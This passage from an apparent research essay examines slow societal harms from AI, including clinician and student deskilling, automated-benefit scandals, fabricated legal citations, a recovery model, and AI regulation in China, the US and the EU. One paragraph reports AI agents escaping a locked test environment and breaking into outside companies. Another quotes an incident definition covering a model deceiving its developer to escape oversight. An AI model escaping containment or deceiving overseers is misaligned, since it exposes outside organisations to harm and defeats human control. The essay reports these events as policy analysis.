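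Researchers would also have to study whole groups. Zhao and colleagues assigned people to give up AI individually, but ties involve at least two people. A participant who phones a friend instead of asking ChatGPT also gives that friend some company, which the trial doesn't count. And the friend may be less willing to talk if he still has a chatbot. Researchers could deal with both problems by randomly assigning entire student residences or workplaces to go without AI, then measuring contact and trust among everyone in them.

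## Whether AI is weakening the competence and accountability of institutions

An institution can fail people even when they trust it and get along with each other. Suppose a benefits office starts using AI to assess claims. Its staff may forget how to assess claims or lose track of who is responsible for each decision. Applicants may also use AI and send the office more paperwork than it can read. Hartzog and Silbey predicted the loss of skill and responsibility mainly from theory. There is now some direct evidence on skill loss and excess paperwork, and two government scandals show what can happen when nobody is accountable for an automated decision.

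### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. This let them compare how 19 doctors, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked without AI before and after they had become used to it. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations.

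But the clinics also began taking more people from their waiting lists at the same time, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even without any loss of skill. The results with AI switched on fit this explanation, since doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

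*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

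| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. When the Polish doctors worked unaided, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone.

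The Norwegian trial does not, however, rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. If the loss is real but temporary, a hospital would be at risk when its AI system failed without warning, but it could rebuild its doctors' skill fairly quickly.

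### Learning with AI

People can also fail to acquire a skill at all. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI system most needs.

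AI did not save significant time either, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others did not. Scores seemed to depend on how people used it. Seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI, while four who let it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

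In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) report a similar pattern among 55 computer science students in Sydney. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming problems, and students with ordinary web search scored 69%. On a quiz about the work two days later, the ChatGPT group answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 52% for the web search group. The ChatGPT group was already behind immediately after the task, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. But some questions were about details of the submitted code, so the quiz partly measured whether students had written their own answers rather than whether they could program.

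Results from longer courses are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. On average, students who had used AI did 0.14 standard deviations better in exams. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.18 to 0.47, is compatible with modest harm or a fair-sized benefit. Three of the studies allowed AI in the exam itself, so they tested the student and the software together.

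The design of the AI tool may explain some of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school pupils, in which an ordinary chatbot improved scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. An employer that lets AI do trainees' work may end up with staff who cannot check that work, but could end up with better staff than before by using AI to coach them.

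### Decisions nobody could explain

Students in Bergh and Vassar's study also estimated how much of their submitted code was their own, averaging 45% with ChatGPT and 81% without. A student who feels she wrote less than half of her program may struggle to explain it, and an official who relied on AI to a similar degree may struggle to justify a decision to the person it affects. Governments faced this problem with much simpler systems before generative AI existed.

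The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013, it used a model that scored applications for the risk of errors and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. Amnesty International found in a 2021 investigation that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

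A check could ruin a family because the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. For example, a mother who received €12,000 in a year and could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole €12,000. If the authority also decided she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could refuse her an ordinary repayment plan. It wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many of these parents had low incomes or came from immigrant families, and some lost their homes.

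Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The authority also withheld documents, and some parents who asked for their files received blacked-out pages. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month.

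The model was only one cause. Some of the worst cases began when human investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped benefits for all its customers. A fairer model would also not have made the law less harsh. But automation made responsibility easier to avoid. Officials had not chosen which forms they checked and could say that the law required the penalty, while judges relied on the authority's account of the facts.

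Australia's Robodebt scheme needed even less technology. From 2015, the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and then correctly reports no earnings for 13 fortnights on benefits. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and issues her a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because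 their earnings are not steady.

The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. People who objected had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some won before a tribunal, and from 2017 one of its members ruled repeatedly that averaging income could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not challenge them in a higher forum where a ruling would have been public. It cancelled individual debts and kept the scheme running until a court case forced it to concede in November 2019.

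A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging income this way would need a change in the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

It is hard to say how much either scandal reduced trust in government. Dutch surveys recorded a fall in trust in national politics in 2021 and 2022, but those years also included the pandemic and the longest coalition negotiations in the country's history. A better test would compare how survey answers changed, from before the false debts to after, among people who received them and similar claimants who did not.

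Both cases show that an institution can lose control of automated decisions without advanced technology. They cannot show that current AI makes government less accountable, since one system mainly ranked forms and the other divided annual income by 26. Current AI could make such errors harder to find, because a language model could give each claimant a different, fluent and lawful-sounding explanation for a debt that did not exist. With Robodebt, anyone with an irregular income could see what was wrong with the arithmetic once someone had explained it.

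### More text than anyone can check

Many procedures rely on writing taking effort. Courts have been able to accept almost any filing because inventing a convincing list of precedents took about as much work as finding real ones. Now a chatbot can invent such a list in seconds, while the other side's lawyer still has to look up every case.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had reached 1,398 cases by May 2026. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in the database that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found that filings with invented citations were increasing both among lawyers and among people without one.

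These figures show rapid growth, though some of it may come from courts checking more carefully. They do not show that courts are overwhelmed. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. That is about three for every thousand new civil cases, since American federal courts receive roughly 75,000 a quarter.

Even rare fabrications can take a lot of time to find when any filing might contain one. Suppose one filing in 100 contains an invented case, each filing cites 20 cases, and a clerk needs five minutes to check each citation. The clerk would spend about 167 hours checking all 100 filings to find the one with the invented case. Courts have mostly tried to shift this work back to the people who file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify that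 the authorities they cite exist. In a case that UIC Law Library describes, a court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it had spent on his AI's fabrications.

Some invented cases end up in rulings. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Such cases matter more than the total, because a judge who adopts an invented precedent has failed at the central task of judging. But higher courts found these errors, so the system for correcting them was still working.

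Science has a similar problem with *peer review*, in which researchers assess one another's papers without pay. The machine-learning conference ICLR received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 a year earlier. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews. The growth in papers partly reflects the growth of the field, and detection software makes mistakes. But a conference with too many papers needs more reviewers, and reviewers who are short of time are more likely to let AI write their reviews. Researchers may then receive a plausible verdict on their work that no expert has reached.

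Employers are also receiving many more applications. The *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 job applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45% more than a year before. If employers respond by letting AI reject most applications, applicants have reason to send even more.

Fake comments were a problem in public consultations before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Officials could discard many of these because they repeated the same wording. AI can word every comment differently, which makes campaigns harder to recognise and increases the risk that officials will dismiss a real citizen's comment as part of one.

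### What institutions gain

AI also helps institutions do their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that a British trial found a benefit in routine practice too. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* notes that doctors have yet to show that finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer or deaths. But the benefit may be largest where doctors have the least experience, since only the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found significantly more polyps with AI.

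Charlotin's database cannot show whether AI has made courts more or less useful to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in it in October 2026. Only 587 involved a lawyer, and many of the others came from people representing themselves. But a tenant who used AI to write an accurate defence against eviction would not appear in the database. AI may relieve some of the burden it creates. A program could check within seconds whether a cited case exists, although it is harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument. Specialised legal research tools are not yet reliable. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

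An institution can perform better with AI even if its staff lose skill. Suppose a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 36% with AI and 22% without it. The hospital finds adenomas in more patients than before as long as AI is available for more than about 43% of examinations, and if the system almost never fails, patients benefit greatly. The Polish clinics, however, recorded lower detection rates than before both with AI and without it, so no amount of AI use would have made up for the loss.

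### Whether anyone would notice

In the hypothetical hospital, the overall detection rate would rise from 28% to almost 36% if AI were nearly always on. A manager who watched only this rate would conclude that the doctors had improved, even though their unaided rate had fallen by six points. Šucha criticizes measuring output for this reason, and Bergh and Vassar's experiment shows how output could hide a loss of skill. A teacher who saw only the programming scores would have put the ChatGPT group 20 points ahead, even though that group remembered less of the work.

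Standard measures can record a failure as a success. The Australian government counted the money it expected to recover through Robodebt as budget savings, so each false debt that someone paid seemed to show the scheme was working. Successful appeals would have been a better warning, but only if someone had collected them and asked why the same mistake kept occurring.

Ordinary records would not have revealed a fall in unaided skill in the Polish clinics either. Budzyń and colleagues could look for one because the clinics were in a trial that switched AI off on certain days. Few institutions would do this routinely, and if AI finds more cancers, patients seen on the days without it would receive worse care. Hospitals could instead use recorded examinations for the periodic tests of unaided work that Šucha proposes. A court could insert invented precedents into practice drafts and count how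 many its clerks caught. A benefits office could ask staff to decide a sample of old claims without the system and explain each decision.

Such tests would need a baseline. An office that first tests its staff without AI five years after adopting it may find that they decide 70% of claims correctly, but it will not know whether they once managed 90%. Staff who joined in the meantime may never have decided a claim alone. Unaided skill is therefore easiest to measure before the office adopts AI, when nobody yet has a reason to think that skill is at risk.

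## Whether societies correct slow harms or let them build up

Slow harms build up only if they grow faster than people repair them. A benefits office that finds its staff have lost skill can retrain them, and a government can cancel false debts it has issued. Responses that counteract a change are *dampening feedback*, as when wrongly accused parents complain, reporters investigate and ministers change the rules. Responses that enlarge a change are *amplifying feedback*, as when a weakened newspaper misses a scandal and the officials involved become more careless.

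In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the best-known scenarios of slow catastrophe include only amplifying feedback. He focuses on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks both describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually reacted to disruptive technology.

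### What gradual scenarios leave out

People respond to what they think is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, Jedlička thinks that whether the public blames AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Economists may still be arguing about AI and remote work when unemployed graduates vote for a party that promises to restrict AI.

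People who share an interpretation can also organise around it. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Political movements later drew their programme from Karl Marx's account of industrial society as a conflict between workers and capitalists. Those movements, and the opponents who organised against them, changed the society he had described. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar in strikes over AI in the creative industries. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than workers in earlier waves of automation. But he also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend the technology.

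Countries also differ in how they receive a technology. Britain's railway companies fought a "gauge war" over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled it in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Politics and war decided these outcomes as much as engineering did. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, China and the European Union, so he doubts that any disempowerment would be global.

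Jedlička's main proposal concerns the "technological singularity", a hypothetical threshold at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. He uses *social singularity* for the point at which responses to the expected arrival of such AI become strong enough to change how it is developed, used or regulated. This could happen before the AI exists. Suppose most voters in 2029 expect AI to take their jobs within five years, and they elect a government that taxes data centres heavily and reserves certain jobs for people. AI might then never replace those voters, partly because they expected it to. Jedlička also describes a future in which people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway.

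### How far the critique reaches

This is a good reason to doubt that current trends lead naturally to disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect things to go well. Conflict does not always correct the harm that provoked it. In one of Jedlička's examples, the printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed. In Kasirzadeh's political example, the government responds to resistance with more surveillance. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

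His historical cases are stronger evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as he says, and industrialisation continued. They also lived in a society that needed their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would lose this source of power, and that AI could help security forces contain a revolt. The Luddites are therefore a poor guide to what would happen once a state hardly needed its workers.

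Slow harms can also be hard to see. Weavers could see the looms that threatened their wages, but officials in a ministry can gradually lose the ability to question a briefing without anyone noticing. Jedlička recognises that some harms become clear only after a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having escaped technological traps before does not guarantee that societies will escape the next one. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

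So he makes a convincing case that dampening feedback exists, without estimating how strong it is or whether it would last.

### Two ways to recover

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let *x* be an institution's capacity to do its job, such as a benefits office's ability to decide claims correctly and explain its decisions. Capacity starts at 1, and AI reduces it by *d* each year.

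Suppose the office can always get help from outside, for example from trainers in other offices. This is *independent recovery*, because it does not require the office to have any capacity left. Each year the office recovers a fraction *r* of whatever it has lost, so its capacity changes by *r*(1 − *x*) − *d*. Capacity stops falling when recovery equals damage, which happens at *x* = 1 − *d*/*r*. If *r* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.02, capacity settles at 0.80. Doubling the damage to 0.04 lowers this to 0.60, but the office doesn't collapse.

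If the office has to rebuild from within, recovery depends on the remaining capacity as well as on the loss, because new staff learn from experienced colleagues and somebody has to be competent enough to notice mistakes. Recovery then becomes *r* · *x*(1 − *x*). With this *dependent recovery*, damage of 0.02 a year leaves capacity at 0.72, which is not much worse than before. But *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than a quarter, so recovery can never exceed 0.025 a year. If damage is greater than that, capacity keeps falling until it reaches zero. With damage of 0.04 a year, this takes about 47 years.

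The table follows both versions with damage of 0.04 a year.

| Year | Capacity with independent recovery | Capacity with dependent recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

After five years, nobody could tell from the office's performance which future it faced. After ten years, the two paths would differ by about two points, less than the margin of error in many surveys. They would separate clearly only in the second decade. Early data on trust or skill therefore can't settle the disagreement about slow harms, however carefully researchers collect them.

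Dependent recovery also creates a deadline for reform. If the office halved the damage to 0.02 a year while its capacity was still above about 0.28, capacity would climb back to 0.72. Below 0.28, the same reform would fail because too little capacity would remain to rebuild from. With damage of 0.04 a year, the office would pass this point in year 37. A sudden crisis that cut capacity from 0.72 to 0.25 would also push the office past it. Capacity would then keep falling even with damage of only 0.02 a year, whereas with independent recovery it would return to 0.80. Such a crisis resembles the trigger in Kasirzadeh's argument.

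*Gradual Disempowerment* in effect assumes dependent recovery, since it claims that the economy, culture and the state each become less able to correct the others. Jedlička's historical cases suggest that pressure for correction can come from people outside a failing institution, and may increase as the harm grows. Real societies probably have some of both. A country whose ministries have lost expertise might import it, but only if other countries have kept theirs, so the differences between countries that Jedlička emphasises could be very valuable.

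### What people did after visible incidents

Several responses to AI in 2026 followed visible events. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

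A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the breach seems to have caused widespread alarm at the companies. But it was not the only reason for the statement. The AI researcher David Krueger described a general unease with many causes, and Anthropic had already warned in June that the world lacked such tools.

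The statement's signatories were worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, which is close to Jedlička's idea of a social singularity. But they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The statement shows that people can organise before a threshold is reached, but it had not yet changed the direction of AI development.

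Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, a law on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, before the Hugging Face breach. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, who cited other incidents: an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility. The House passed the bill unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

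The law focuses on the kind of danger its sponsors described. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a controlled test, to escape oversight in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The largest developers will also need annual independent audits from 2028. These are sensible ways to detect an accident, but if Illinois caseworkers gradually lost the ability to question automated decisions, there would be no incident to report.

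### What people did about slow harms

Governments also acted on slow harms in 2026 without waiting for a disaster. China's regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, according to China Daily's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules prohibit providers from designing these services to replace real social relationships or make users emotionally dependent, and require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

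The evidence behind China's rules on AI companion bots was only suggestive. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they would rather talk to AI than to other people. It also reports that experts warned conflict-free conversation with AI could weaken people's ability to manage real relationships and lead to a broader decline in social connection. A single survey can't show such a decline, but the Chinese government acted anyway, so a society can respond to a slow harm before researchers have established it.

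The rules immediately led the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, to shut down the characters users had created, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users. The Straits Times' *'Like my lover'* quotes people grieving for companions they had talked to for years. It is much less clear whether the rules will strengthen ties between people. Doubao's owner directed users to another of its apps, built around chatting with characters, and smaller apps kept running. Just Security adds that the safety assessments providers must file do not measure emotional dependence as a separate category.

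The rules also exempt work assistants and other tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Yet most participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial used AI mainly for productivity, and they still became less lonely when they gave it up for two weeks. If that result is right, the rules may miss much of the AI use that replaces human contact. The rules could also make another slow harm worse. They require platforms to look for signs of distress and dependence in very private conversations, which gives platforms a reason to watch their users more closely.

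California's response took longer and met more opposition. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill on employers' use of automated systems in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Among other objections, he said that it "fails to directly address incidents of misuse", according to HR Dive. When a harm builds up through many small decisions, however, there is rarely a clear incident to address. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person has to check its output against other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews.

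Organised workers were important to this result, as Jedlička would expect. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, according to the California State Senate. Visible incidents don't entirely explain the contrast with Illinois, because the two laws also differ in scope. The Illinois law places its heaviest duties on a few very large developers, while California's could affect almost any employer, which gives many more businesses a reason to object.

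The narrower law still leaves out some slow harms. It no longer covers hiring, so ten employers could use the same program to reject the same qualified applicant and still comply. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes a companion law on mass layoffs caused mainly by automation. The law will require employers to state which jobs they are automating and how many people will lose work, and a state agency will publish summaries. This will give researchers a record they lack now. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, and layoff notices will not count graduates who were never hired.

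### What the responses can and cannot establish

These cases contradict any scenario in which society does nothing while slow harms accumulate. They are less useful for judging how often correction succeeds, because a list of responses can only include harms that somebody has noticed. If an institution were losing expertise without anyone realising, there would be no bill, union campaign or letter to count. It is also too early to judge the laws by their effects, as California's limit on automated dismissal does not start until July 2027.

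Which kind of recovery is more realistic depends on whether correction slows down as institutions weaken. Researchers could test this by recording when the first good evidence of a particular harm appeared in different countries, and how long each government took to act. If countries with weaker courts, newspapers and civil services took much longer to act on equally serious harm, recovery would appear to depend on the strength of those institutions. Robodebt offers some support for this, since the tribunal decisions that identified its error went unpublished, and better reporting might have ended the scheme sooner. But a court case did eventually end it, so one part of the state could still correct another.

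The comparison would be difficult because countries with weak institutions may also discover harms later. A government might then appear to respond within a year to a problem that had existed for ten. Researchers would also have to estimate when each harm began.

### Whether slow harms have time to build up

If very capable AI arrives soon, slow harms may have little time to build up before more urgent dangers overtake them. Forecasts published in 2026 disagree widely about how soon that will be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would be 40 to 64 times longer after two years. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general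 intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

In the invented benefits office, damage of 0.04 a year would leave capacity at about 0.93 after two years with either kind of recovery. After 24 years, capacity would be 0.64 with independent recovery and 0.49 with dependent recovery. Someone who expects AI to transform society by 2028 therefore has a reason to worry more about alignment than about the gradual decline of offices and courts.

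But faster progress might also do more damage each year. If AI removed 0.20 a year, the office's capacity would fall to about 0.63 in two years. People would be more likely to notice such a rapid decline but would have much less time to act. California will have taken about 28 months to go from introducing its first bill on automated decisions at work to putting the narrower law into effect. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI call recent incidents a "warning shot" and say that AI is likely to advance faster than government can currently act. They therefore ask the companies to agree on a pace that outsiders can verify.

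Slower AI progress gives harms more time to accumulate and people more time to respond. Researchers could run long studies, and legislators could replace failed laws with better ones. The extra decades would do limited damage if the harms didn't affect a society's ability to correct them. But if the harms weakened that ability, institutions could pass the point where reform still works, even though the problem never seemed urgent in any single year.

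Forecasts of general intelligence matter most for gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that can replace most human work. The erosion of courts could continue even if AI stopped improving. According to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical about how much AI will raise productivity, thinks it will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. If he is right, most people will still have work in 2036 and could threaten to withhold it to bargain for a lasting share of what AI produces.

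## What a separate category would change in law, research and company practice

Naming slow erosion as a category would matter only if it made somebody act differently. The European Union is a good test because its laws on AI and online platforms already mention harm to society. Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to 20 million people in the EU. The chatbot runs on an ordinary model, gives accurate information and never encourages self-harm. Over five years, its users gradually see less of their friends, and some of those friends, who have never used it, become lonelier too. Several European laws might apply to this company, but none clearly requires it to find out whether these changes are happening.

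### A companion chatbot under European law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as it stood in May 2026, includes risks with negative effects on "the society as a whole", which seems to cover slow societal harms. But the risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A less advanced model could make people lonelier without meeting this condition. Even simple methods can do great damage, as Robodebt did by dividing incomes by 26.

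Providers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code to comply with these duties. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists five types of risk. One is risk to society as a whole, with examples that include public mental health, democratic processes and concentration of power. A provider has to draw on these examples when it lists possible risks, but it then judges for itself which of them are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must always assess four other risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

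Manipulation comes closest to slow erosion, since it includes changing what large populations believe or do. But the Code describes it as "strategic distortion", which fits a propaganda campaign better than a friendly chatbot that isolates its users without anyone having designed it to.

The Code also lists six features that count towards treating a risk as systemic. The companion's effect on friendship fits three of them, because it grows with the number of users, could set off other problems and might be hard to reverse. It fits the other three poorly, because it is slow, couldn't be caused by a small group or single event, and doesn't clearly increase with the model's capabilities. None of the six features is essential, so a slow harm could still qualify. The Code includes speed because a fast harm may outpace attempts to limit it. That is reasonable, but a slow harm can also go unaddressed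 if nobody notices it.

The experts who led the drafting want these duties to stay narrow. They say in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and they worry that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold makes sense for dangers that only the most capable models can create, but it would not help with the companion, whose effect depends on how many people use it and for how long.

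The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bases some duties on the number of users. Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and report on them every year (Watolla, 2026, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*). A very large video platform therefore has to consider whether its recommendations are damaging public debate, even if every video is legal and the software is simple.

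This is much closer to a duty to look for slow erosion, but it is hard to enforce. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), notes that the Act sets no threshold at which a regulator must act on gradual and lawful damage to democracy. The duty may not cover the companion at all, since a service where people talk privately to a machine may be neither a platform nor a search engine.

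Other rules cover parts of the problem. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause harm, but the companion chatbot could cause harm without them, just by being pleasant. Product safety law covers mental health, so an authority could act if the chatbot soon gave its users anxiety or poor sleep. But according to Kommerskollegium, long-term influence on behaviour doesn't fit the way authorities enforce that law.

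Incident reports would probably miss the harm as well. The AI Act defines serious incidents as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include damage to society as such. Under the Code, a provider must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, and give the start and end dates as best it can. Nobody could give a start date for a harm as gradual as 20 million people losing touch with their friends.

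Kommerskollegium wants the EU to recognise "collective societal risks" explicitly, spell out how the Digital Services Act applies to influence on behaviour, and give authorities better access to data. It does not ask for a new law. It compares the present rules to early European laws on chemicals, which dealt with one substance or hazard at a time. Those laws could not manage repeated exposure to many chemicals at once, so the EU adopted a broader system that considers their combined risks. Similarly, a regulator that tested five companion apps separately might approve them all and miss what happens to people who use several of them for years.

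Recognizing slow societal harms as a separate category could improve the yearly reports of large platforms, particularly if regulators told the platforms what to measure and compared the results over five or ten years. It would do less about AI companions, because regulators would still need a law that clearly applied to them.

### Legal rights without a personal injury

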